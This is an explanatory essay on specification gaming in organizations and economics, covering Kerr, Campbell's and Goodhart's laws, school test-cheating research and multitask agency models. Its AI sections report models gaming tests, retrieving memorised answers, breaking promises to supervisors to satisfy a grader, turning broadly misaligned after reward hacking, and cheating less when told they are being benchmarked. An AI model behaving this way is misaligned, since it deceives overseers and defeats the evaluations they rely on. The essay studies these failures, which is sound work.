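# Specification gaming in organizations and economics: Kerr, Campbell's law, multitask agency and incomplete contracts

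## Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding one behavior while hoping for another

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated objective or measure in a way that defeats its purpose. It can arise whenever one party, the principal, wants something done by another, the agent, who may have aims of its own. Principals can seldom observe what they value well enough to reward it exactly, so they reward something they can count, called the performance measure. For example, a publisher who wants good books but pays by the page is using page count as the performance measure and can expect long books.

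When the agent is a trained AI system, researchers usually use the term "reward hacking", though usage varies somewhat. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" for exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation machinery, such as a set of automated tests, though in practice the two overlap heavily.

An early example in AI comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI used in 2016 to train agents by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions raise a numerical reward. The game gives players points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress around it. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the researchers had assumed a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead,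 the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) later explained the case as one of faulty reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward depends on the change in the value of the agent's position, so a loop back to the starting point earns nothing overall. The targets in the lagoon gave points again on every lap. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the researchers had rewarded points while hoping for a finished race.

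Steven Kerr, a management scholar, had described that pattern in human organizations four decades earlier. His article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" appeared in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1975, and he revised it in 1995. Kerr (1995) starts from a premise few psychologists would dispute, that most organisms look for information about which activities are rewarded and then do those things, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the near exclusion of everything else. He argues that many reward systems reward behavior the rewarder is trying to discourage and don't reward the behavior the rewarder wants. In such cases, employees whose manager complains that they are lazy or self-serving may have understood the reward system correctly.

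### Job placements and insurance claims

One of Kerr's 1975 examples concerns vocational rehabilitation, the public service that helps disabled people into work. Many American states rewarded counselors for the number of clients they placed in any position for 60 days or more. So counselors put people into jobs for which they had little interest and few qualifications, waited about two months, and then placed them somewhere else to be counted again. They also competed for clients with good skills and passed over the severely disabled, who took longer to place. The counselors didn't falsify the placements, which did last 60 days, but the count was a poor measure of whether clients had found lasting work.

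In the other example, a large insurance company in the eastern United States, several measures interacted. The company wanted its claims staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained loudly when they received too little but mostly kept quiet when they received too much. A physician's statement often left it unclear which of two procedures the surgeon had performed, and the procedures carried different benefits. Writing to ask would have hurt the clerk on a separate measure, the percentage of claims paid within two days. "When in doubt, pay it out!" was an informal rule that new employees soon learned.

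The company also gave pay rises. An "outstanding" worker got 5 percent, and a section could have no more than two of them. Nearly everyone else counted as "above average" and got 4 percent. Workers whose negligence would have got them fired at many other firms got 3 percent. Hard work was therefore worth one percentage point. But an employee who was absent or late three times in six months forfeited the whole rise, so attendance was worth four or five points, and the company got attendance instead of the performance it hoped for.

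The rule did not even produce attendance reliably, because it counted absences rather than days absent. A ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one, and a worker with two absences on record did best to stay away until the older one was more than six months old.

Kerr later revised his account of how the raises affected the overpayments. In 1975 he wrote that the nearly flat raises softened the problem, because with only one percent at stake, many employees did not bother to follow the pay-it-out norm. In 1995 he wrote that the raises made the situation "even worse", but he kept the observation that employees tended to ignore the norm. The 1975 reading is surely the better one. A weak incentive gives people little reason to game a bad measure, though it also gives them little reason to work.

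### The survey and its limits

Most of the article consists of anecdotes like these, but it also reports a survey of a midwestern manufacturer whose managers were unhappy with the climate in the firm. Kerr gave employees a list of actions and asked them to rate how much approval or disapproval each would bring, on a seven-point scale. He compared the answers from two divisions by job level. In Division A, 37 percent of respondents at the lowest levels expected approval for being a "yes man", while none of the 17 respondents at the top levels did. Employees at the lower levels of Division B reported much less approval for conformity. Division A's managers had complained in interviews about timidity and apple-polishing among their subordinates, who appeared to be behaving in the ways they thought their managers rewarded.

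The data support less than this neat fit suggests. Kerr measured what employees believed would bring approval, but he had no record of what managers actually approved, paid for or promoted. He also had no figures from other companies, so nobody can say whether 37 percent is high. The top group had only 17 people, and if they are treated as a sample, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16 percent. That still leaves a gap between the levels, but the gap may reflect senior people's motive to deny that they give approval in return for flattery, since the approval in question is theirs.

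Kerr did not rely much on the survey. In his 1995 postscript, he recalled that two reviewers had disagreed about the manuscript, that its tone had disturbed them, and that he had added "a bit of the great academic cure-all, data" as part of a compromise.

The revised article gives outcome figures for one example. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists received $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging the same person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Kerr gives no rate from a county that paid a flat fee, so the effect of the fee difference is unclear, and the rate may be high because families bring such proceedings mainly when the incapacity is plain. The case for his thesis rests on the plausibility of the mechanism and how easily readers think of their own examples, not on any measurement of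 how much behavior changes when the reward does.

### Causes and remedies

Kerr named four causes. First, managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and look for simple numerical standards even in work too unpredictable for them. Campbell's law, about what happens to a measure once decisions depend on it, covers similar ground. Second, managers overemphasize highly visible behavior. A university rewards publication because it can count a professor's publications far more easily than it can judge the teaching. Holmström and Milgrom later formalized this point in their model of an agent with several tasks. Third, some rewarders are hypocritical. They are getting what they want and merely say otherwise, as when judges promise to be tough on crime in campaigns that defense attorneys largely pay for. Fourth, concern for morality or equity can override efficiency. An army that sends each soldier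 home after a fixed tour spreads the danger fairly, but it also removes the soldier's personal stake in ending the war.

By Kerr's own account, only the fascination with objective criteria and the bias toward visible behavior are cases of rewarding the wrong thing. A hypocrite never hoped for the behavior he claims to want, and an army that chooses fairness has accepted a tradeoff. This caveat weakens the thesis more than Kerr seems to have noticed, because an outsider can rarely tell the cases apart. The manufacturer's managers may have disliked yes-men, or they may have enjoyed them and been embarrassed to say so, and the survey answers would look the same either way.

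Kerr considered three remedies in 1975. An organization could select people who already share its goals, but he thought the research on selection gave little reason for hope. It could train people to share its goals, but he found the evidence on training discouraging too. That left changing the reward system, which works on people as they are. The 1995 version of the article left out selection and training. Kerr advised managers to begin by finding out what their organization currently rewards, since they would probably be surprised. He granted that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work whatever the formal rewards, and he called the rewarder in such cases "only a fortunate bystander".

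### Two objections

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that what Kerr called folly is often sound practice in organizations with contradictory goals. They describe three conditions under which this is so. A police department's official goal is to fight crime, yet much of its useful work resembles social work, and a chief who rewarded only crime fighting would harm both the force and the public. During great change, such as the environmental clean-up of Eastern Europe, a government may have to support a heavily polluting factory for a while to reach a cleaner economy later. In a matrix structure, where an employee answers to both a product manager and the head of a specialist department, no one can make the two sets of demands consistent. Boettger and Greer conclude that organizations should teach people to handle inconsistent demands.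 They reject what they see as Kerr's ambition, an organization in which "no one needs goodness".

The police example does not count against Kerr, at least not directly. The department values the social work it rewards, even though its official description of itself leaves that work out, so it is not rewarding something it wants to discourage. Kerr's own discussion of politicians relies on the same gap between official and operative goals. The factory knowingly chose its rewards as a temporary measure. Neither case excuses the insurer, which had no hidden reason to overpay claims. But both show that a mismatch between an organization's stated purpose and its rewards is not enough to show folly.

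The matrix structure poses a more serious problem. If two legitimate demands conflict, the employee still has to judge between them however the rewards are adjusted, so Kerr's preferred remedy can't resolve the conflict. Boettger and Greer must then rely on training, which Kerr had given up on. Their argument explains why organizations need training to work, but it doesn't show that training works.

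In a later criticism from accounting, *On the folly of hoping for A*, Manzoni (2008) observed that the literature on management control had narrowed Kerr's "reward system" to incentive pay and had stopped examining the other ways companies shape behavior. Writers had come to treat measurement plus payment as sufficient. This criticism is fair to Kerr's readers but mostly doesn't apply to Kerr himself, who counts prestige, a safe return from war and a boss's approval as rewards.

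Manzoni's further suggestion does apply to Kerr's argument. Drawing on work in economics and psychology, Manzoni argues that intense alignment of incentives may be self-fulfilling and hence counterproductive. The natural reading is that people whom a firm treats as responsive only to pay may become so. In his "fortunate bystander" remark, Kerr assumes that unpaid goodwill either exists or doesn't, and that the reward system doesn't change it. If rewards also alter what people care about, a bad reward system does damage that correcting the formula will not fully undo.

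### Coding models and the reward for passing tests

For AI systems that possibility is the normal case, because reward helps produce the agent. Developers want coding models to write working code, but when they train the models by reinforcement learning on software problems, they commonly give the reward when the code passes a suite of automated tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists passing tests among the proxies on which modern training depends. Passing tests is an objective criterion of the kind Kerr's managers liked.

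The results fit Kerr's argument. Rogero cites an audit in which the software company Cursor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems and judged that in 63 percent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved a known answer instead of working one out. Stating the hope in words does not help much either. In 2025 the evaluation organization METR tried several versions of one prompt on a model that gamed its task 80 percent of the time. The rate was still 80 percent with an added request not to cheat, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended.

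Kerr's premise was that agents look for information about what brings rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that follows its developers' intentions behaves identically to one that follows its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of the same model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

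The team ran this experiment on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards completion, and 24 percent when they said it rewards honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The absolute levels deserve less weight, since both sets of documents made the earlier version break the promise less often than usual, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. But the growth of the gap from 16 points to 78 is evidence that training had made the model more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Kerr took that responsiveness as given in most organisms, while in this model reward seems to have strengthened it.

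### Reward that changes the agent

A model that learns to game its tests may also acquire other bad dispositions. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misconduct leads to harmful behavior in unrelated situations. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce such a result, which Anthropic had published in November 2025 using its own models and training environments. They used openly available models from two families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and rewarded them mainly for passing tests on hard programming problems. The tests had three deliberate weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one setting the researchers described the weaknesses in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. In another they taught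 the models about the weaknesses beforehand through about 70,000 invented documents.

The models learned to hack in most runs, although the GPT-OSS models failed to learn it from the documents alone. Wider misalignment was inconsistent. In the document setting, the worst run averaged 12.8 percent misaligned behavior across six evaluations, mostly because of one that tests whether a model will frame a colleague. The model scored 65 percent on that evaluation and between 2.5 and 5.5 percent on three of the others. A second run with a different random seed scored 39 percent on the framing test.

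There are also confounds. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, and one comparison model, trained with the weaknesses closed, also drifted somewhat. Models seem to learn the hack reliably from reward, and sometimes to learn something broader under conditions nobody has yet identified.

A claims clerk in Kerr's example who paid when in doubt would presumably have stopped once the insurer began to audit overpayments. Coding models may keep looking for a shortcut after it stops working. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment hardened so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems, and tried increasingly specialized methods as the simpler ones failed. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training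 environments that did leak answers, which would mean that the habit persisted after it was no longer rewarded.

Kerr's remedies have counterparts in AI training, and his ranking of them holds up fairly well there. Character training, which tries to give a model stable values or rules, corresponds to his remedy of changing the employee's goals. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that models given character training still learned to cheat when they then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to limit the wider damage by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good conduct, but this did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

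A related technique, inoculation prompting, has done better. Developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is not disobeying anyone. In Kerr's terms, they still reward A but no longer say they hope for B. Rogero counts it among the more successful mitigations, though it has known gaps and no settled explanation of why it works.

Changing the reward is still the most direct approach, but it takes a lot of work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports auditing its training environments before and throughout the run, much as Kerr advised managers to find out what behavior they were really rewarding, and merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some environments had exposed the answers, and others had lacked a problem statement. Most of these flaws became apparent only once increasingly capable models were optimizing for the reward.

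Measured rates of cheating are now very low for some systems. The safety firm Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of them, against 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Kerr's aside about pretending may apply to such low rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post whose author calls the work very tentative, describes a test environment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of attempts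 without it and 53 percent with it.

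## Campbell's law: what happens to a measure that decisions depend on

If a model behaves better when its prompt mentions a benchmark, its benchmark score is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Measures of people can become unreliable in a similar way once jobs or money depend on the results. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for testing social programs, proposed two "pessimistic laws" about this in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Later writers merged them into Campbell's law. He had presented the paper in Hungary in 1974, and a journal version followed in 1979.

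Campbell wrote that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt" the very activity that it should be tracking. The first claim is about the indicator, and the second is about the activity it measures. If a police force leaves burglaries out of its records, its crime rate is false, but its policing may be no worse than before. Strictly, Campbell predicts only that the pressure on the indicator will grow. An institution might resist that pressure, and he hoped some would.

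Campbell stated the laws near the end of a long argument for testing social programs by experiment. He wanted administrators with more applicants than places to choose among them by lottery, because otherwise a program's effect is hard to separate from differences between the people who enter it and those who don't. But an experiment still needs an outcome measure, such as a test score or a crime rate, and a lottery can establish that a program raised the score without establishing that a higher score still means what it used to. He therefore counted corrupted indicators among the major problems for his own project and expected the problem to get worse as quantitative evaluation spread.

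### Campbell's cases

Campbell called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". He began with Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

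Campbell also discusses police departments that administrators and the public judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, he describes officers who failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crimes. Outsiders could hardly check, since nobody else kept a record of the complaints. These practices corrupted only the number, but use of the clearance rate also distorted justice. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, so a man who admitted to more crimes got less punishment. Skolnick believed that many such confessions were false. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police also corrupted crime statistics by underrecording offenses and moving others into less serious categories.

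*Performance Contracting in Education* (Hall and Stucker, 1971) describes an arrangement in which a private company teaches a selected group of pupils and is paid according to their measured achievement. Nearly 100 American school districts had tried it for reading and mathematics. In Texarkana, the contractors taught pupils the answers to items that would appear on the final test. When this was discovered, they replied that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test. The contract did reward higher scores, which makes the case a clear instance of specification gaming. It supports both of Campbell's claims, because the scores stopped showing what the pupils knew and the lessons taught particular answers instead of general competence.

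An activity can also be distorted while the count remains accurate. When Soviet planners set a nail factory's target by weight, the factory reported its tonnage correctly but made the largest nails it could. It made the smallest nails it could when they set the target by number.

The American military introduced the body count in Vietnam as a reform, counting only bodies left on the battlefield because earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been unverifiable and unbelievably large. Commanders then judged individual units by the count, and senior officers passed the pressure down to the field. It was often unclear who was a combatant in this guerrilla war, so soldiers could raise the figure by killing civilians and counting them as enemies. Campbell attributes Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre to this pressure, and concludes that the count lost its military value and also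 corrupted the conduct of the war. The general mechanism is believable, but he offers no evidence that the weekly body count caused that particular massacre, which could have had other causes.

### Remedies

Campbell wanted researchers to study what helps people uncover corruption and to build it into institutions. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and in a later experiment in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog. He suggested using several indicators and recognizing that each was imperfect, though he acknowledged that an earlier writer doubted this would help. He also wanted evaluators to collect the judgments of staff, clients and their families. If a number contradicted those judgments, he wanted evaluators to treat it as suspect until someone could explain the discrepancy.

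Campbell's most radical proposal was that evaluators should judge programs and never people. He thought this was morally right, but admitted it was also prudent, since administrators whose careers are at stake can sabotage an evaluation. The drawback is that a measure with no effect on careers can't motivate anyone.

Campbell also recommended studying indicators that seemed relatively immune to corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The census is a weak example because, by his own account, hardly anyone had been using it. The cost-of-living index is a better example because he lists it among the indicators that already guide decisions. Heavy use therefore does not always corrupt a number, in this case plausibly because the officials who collect the prices gain nothing from a high or low result.

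### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which people often equate with Campbell's law, came from a different problem, the control of the money supply in Britain. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote about it in 1975. Economists had found a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, which suggested that the authorities could control the quantity of money by changing interest rates. The relation broke down after a reform in 1971 let banks compete more freely for deposits. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control.

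In Goodhart's monetary example, an old correlation stops holding because banks and depositors respond to new conditions, without anyone having to falsify a figure or look good on one. Campbell's law concerns people who are judged by the indicator and therefore have a reason to change it. The popular slogan about measures that become targets is a later paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and is closer to Campbell's law than to Goodhart's monetary economics.

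### Chicago, Kenya and India

Schools provide better evidence than anecdotes because economists have measured what happens when decisions start to depend on test scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who tampered with pupils' tests. The study's data included every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

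They combined two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores that vanished the next year, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. They ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes and computed

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers across many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. In most classrooms the two signs were only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the chance of a jump and fall rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how often a jump and fall would occur in those classes if the weak relation held there too, and counted the excess as cheating. They found cheating in roughly 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year. This estimate is a minimum, because the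 method misses most moderate cheating. In a simulation that changed three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the cheating 4 percent of the time.

In 2002 the school system allowed the method to be checked by retesting classes under supervision. In the classes where cheating was most likely, the reading gain fell from 28.8 points on the original test to 12.6 on the retest. In classes with large gains but ordinary answers, the gain went from 20.6 points to 21.1. This is strong evidence that the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

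Cheating also rose with the stakes. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils who missed minimum scores. In a class one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the estimated cheating rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, from a base of 1.1 percent per test. Classes well above average, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Jacob and Levitt's results thus confirm Campbell's claim that pressure corrupts the indicator, at least where the pressure was greatest, but their method provides little evidence on whether teaching got worse.

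*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compares a rewarded measure with an unrewarded one in Kenya. A charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools chosen at random from 100. The prizes were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary and depended on the whole school's results in district exams. To stop teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the formula gave a very low score to any pupil who missed the exam.

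By the second year, the program schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. About two-thirds of that difference came from more pupils taking the exam. Pupils who took it averaged 38 points, while the formula gave absent pupils about 13, averaged over seven subjects. Raising participation by 7 percentage points therefore added about 1.8 points to the average, or 0.14 standard deviations. Higher marks among those who took the exam added the remaining 0.08.

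On a separate exam that earned no prizes, the estimated gain was about zero. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but they did not come to school more often or assign more homework, and the dropout rate did not change. Glewwe and colleagues interpret this as effort aimed narrowly at the prize formula. Some of their estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant. The prize score became a worse guide to learning, but they found no sign that broader learning fell and no clear evidence that teaching suffered.

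Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, report a much better result from 300 rural schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A third of the schools offered each teacher a bonus for their own pupils' gains, a third offered a bonus for the whole school's gains, and a third offered none. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the schools without bonuses. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which earned no bonus. If teachers had just moved effort from unrewarded subjects to rewarded ones, scores in science and social studies should have fallen. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better on questions that had not appeared on earlier tests and on questions that presented familiar material in an unfamiliar way.

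The designers had tried to anticipate gaming. Apart from a small threshold in the first year, the bonus rose steadily with the average gain. There was no pass mark that would have encouraged teachers to concentrate on pupils just below it. Outside teams gave the tests, checked pupils' identities and supervised the grading. Two cases of cheating still occurred in the second year, and the researchers dropped them from the analysis.

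Several things could explain why India's program did better than Kenya's. Kenyan families had to pay a fee for the district exam, so teachers could raise their school's score under the prize formula simply by persuading more pupils to take it. In India the test was given at the school, and attrition was about the same with and without bonuses. Kenya's prizes went to whole schools, and in India school-wide bonuses produced smaller gains than individual ones (0.15 against 0.28 standard deviations). Kenya's exams were also mostly multiple choice, unlike India's. Teachers' unused effort can't be the whole explanation, because teachers were absent about a fifth of the time in Kenya and a quarter in India, and neither program improved attendance.

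The Kenyan and Indian results may differ partly because of the tests used as checks. Kenya's second exam had a different format from the rewarded one, whereas India's tests in unrewarded subjects included some multiple-choice questions. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that general test-taking skill could have helped Indian pupils on those tests. Only the choice between individual and school-wide bonuses varied within an experiment, so it is unknown how much each of the other features contributed.

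Campbell's law is compatible with all three results, which is a weakness as well as a strength. Campbell says that pressure to corrupt a measure increases as it is used more for decisions, but he doesn't say by how much. A reward can corrupt a score slightly and still produce enough extra teaching to leave pupils better off, as it seems to have done in India. Someone deciding whether to attach money to a test needs to know how large the corruption will be, which appears to depend on who handles the answer sheets, what else raises the score and how similar test preparation is to good teaching.

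### AI benchmarks

AI developers are under pressure to score well on benchmarks because their customers and investors compare models by their scores. Three faults can make those scores misleading, and only some of them are corruption in Campbell's sense.

Selective reporting is the clearest case. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to choose between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. The companies benefit from ranking high and choose which results are counted, much like police who leave unsolved complaints out of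 the record.

Training on test items is harder to classify. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that it had helped to select in 2024, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. This raises scores, as it did in Texarkana, but the problems come from public code, so a developer who gathers training text from the web can pick up the answers by accident. Training on them is corruption if developers seek out the answers, or neglect to filter them out because they welcome a high score. Nobody can tell from the score alone which happened, but testing the model on new problems can show how much of the score to discount, as a second exam did for the researchers in Kenya.

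OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. This is ordinary measurement error, like the census's undercount of young black men in Campbell's Chicago, and would exist even if nobody cared about the score. But it makes leaked answers more useful, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that may reject a different, equally correct fix.

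## Holmström and Milgrom's model of an agent with several tasks

Campbell's law leaves open how much money an employer should attach to a measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom addressed this question with a model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The standard theory of incentives was based on an agent with one task, and it implied that employers who could measure output well should pay for it. Yet many such employers paid fixed wages. Holmström and Milgrom explained this by arguing that most jobs contain several tasks, and that paying for one also affects how much effort goes into the others.

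In their model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task. These efforts, t = (t₁, t₂, …), bring the principal a benefit B(t) and cost the agent C(t). The principal sees only noisy signals of the efforts, and pays the agent a fixed amount plus α₁ for each unit of the first signal, α₂ for each unit of the second, and so on, where each α is an incentive strength.

Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that pay that rises in a straight line with results is optimal for an agent who works continuously and can watch the results accumulate. A bonus for reaching a monthly target, by contrast, would give a salesperson who had already reached it a reason to hold further sales back for the next month.

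Noise in the signals makes the agent's pay uncertain, and r measures how much the agent dislikes that. The principal has to compensate the agent for both effort and risk, so the best contract is the one with the largest joint surplus,

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα'Σα,

given that the agent will choose whatever efforts suit it. Here α is the list of incentive strengths, and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the errors in the signals. The last term is the cost of risk. With a single signal it is ½rσ₁²α₁², where σ₁² is the variance of the error. The fixed part of the pay only divides the surplus between the two parties.

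### The best incentive when one task is unmeasured

Suppose a teacher has two tasks, teaching basic skills and teaching pupils to think, and tests measure only the first. The best incentive strength is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The subscripts on B and C mark rates of change. B₁ is the marginal benefit of effort on the first task, and C₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of that effort rises. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The tasks are substitutes in effort if C₁₂ is positive, as when they compete for the same hours, and complements if it is negative.

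The numerator is the gain from the incentive minus the value of the work it displaces. The teacher earns nothing extra for the second task and works on it only until more of it would become a burden. When the tasks are substitutes, each additional unit of effort on the first task removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units from the second, each worth B₂. The denominator reduces the incentive because of risk. It is larger when the agent is more risk averse, the measure is noisier, or effort responds less to pay. The expression in parentheses is the increase in α₁ needed to get one more unit of measured effort.

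In the following example, displacement cancels the whole benefit of extra measured effort. Let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂, so that the agent enjoys doing a little of each task, and let rσ₁² = 1. Let B = t₁ + 2t₂ (linear for simplicity), so that the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one. An additional unit of measured effort is worth 1, but it displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and that half unit is also worth 1. The best α₁ is therefore 0. The agent puts 0.67 into each task, and the joint surplus is 2.67.

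If the principal sets α₁ at 0.5, the efforts become 1.33 and 0.33. The benefit is still 2, but the surplus falls to about 2.38 because the work costs the agent more and the pay is risky. A principal who considers the measured task by itself would make this mistake, since the formula gives 0.5 when the tasks do not interact (C₁₂ = 0). More accurate tests would not help, because the numerator is zero regardless of how small the noise is.

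If the tasks are complements, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the best α₁ is about 1.14, which is more than the measured task is worth on its own, because paying for it also draws effort into the unmeasured one. A similar effect may explain why the Indian teachers' bonuses raised scores in subjects that earned no bonus.

The same framework covers agents who raise the measure without doing the work. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) considers a measure that counts two activities equally when the principal values only one of them. Increasing α brings more of both, so the principal should set it lower than if the useful activity were the only one. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to each customer. As the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge.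 The sham accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

### When a fixed wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom's first proposition gives conditions under which the principal should pay nothing at all for measured performance. Their example is a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Three assumptions matter:

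- The unmeasured task is essential. Without any effort on it, the whole job is worth nothing to the owner.
- The contractor will do some work without incentive pay, up to a total of t̄ hours, and is willing to divide those hours as the owner asks.
- Only the total matters to the contractor, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

With a fixed wage, the owner gets t̄ hours and can choose how best to divide them. Any positive payment for punctuality moves all the contractor's effort to punctuality, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for punctuality removes all effort from it and also reduces the total hours worked. The fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In the one-task theory, a principal could let a risk-neutral agent keep the whole value of the work, but here nobody can measure that value.

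This sharp conclusion depends on strong assumptions. If an hour on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, the smallest bonus for one task shifts all effort to it. With costs like those in the numerical example, effort moves gradually, and the best incentive may be weak without being zero. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this for a related result about employees. Also, few unmeasured tasks are essential in their strict sense, which requires the work to be worthless without them. A kitchen fitted by a rude contractor, for example, still has some value.

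The assumption about unpaid work is more plausible than it first appears, because it requires only that some work be more pleasant than none. Kerr treated such unpaid effort as the employer's good fortune, but in this model the employer influences it, because a strong incentive on one task can draw effort away from the others.

### Separating tasks and restricting activities

Holmström remarked that Kerr's article warned against cases like Wells Fargo but offered few other ways to motivate people. Several follow from the model. One is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The first can then have strong incentives without neglecting other tasks, and the second can have weak ones. Holmström and Milgrom show that this is the best arrangement even for two identical workers, provided that the principal can group many small tasks freely. Often the tasks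 can't be separated. For example, the speed and care with which a clock is assembled both depend on the person assembling it.

The principal can also forbid activities that compete with the main job. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit on how long people talk. In the model, the principal should forbid more activities when performance in the main job is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission loses money by chatting, and so needs fewer rules than a clerk on a fixed wage. Some of the banned activities are valuable in moderation, but the agent would do too much of them. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the rigid rules of a bureaucracy can be a sensible response to poor measurement.

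Ownership also affects incentives. Fast-food companies typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales after royalties. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, and so has a reason not to neglect it for this month's sales. Earlier researchers had found that in the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent agents. Both patterns fit the model, but Holmström and Milgrom already knew of them when they wrote, and other theories can also explain them.

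### Output and defects in Chinese factories

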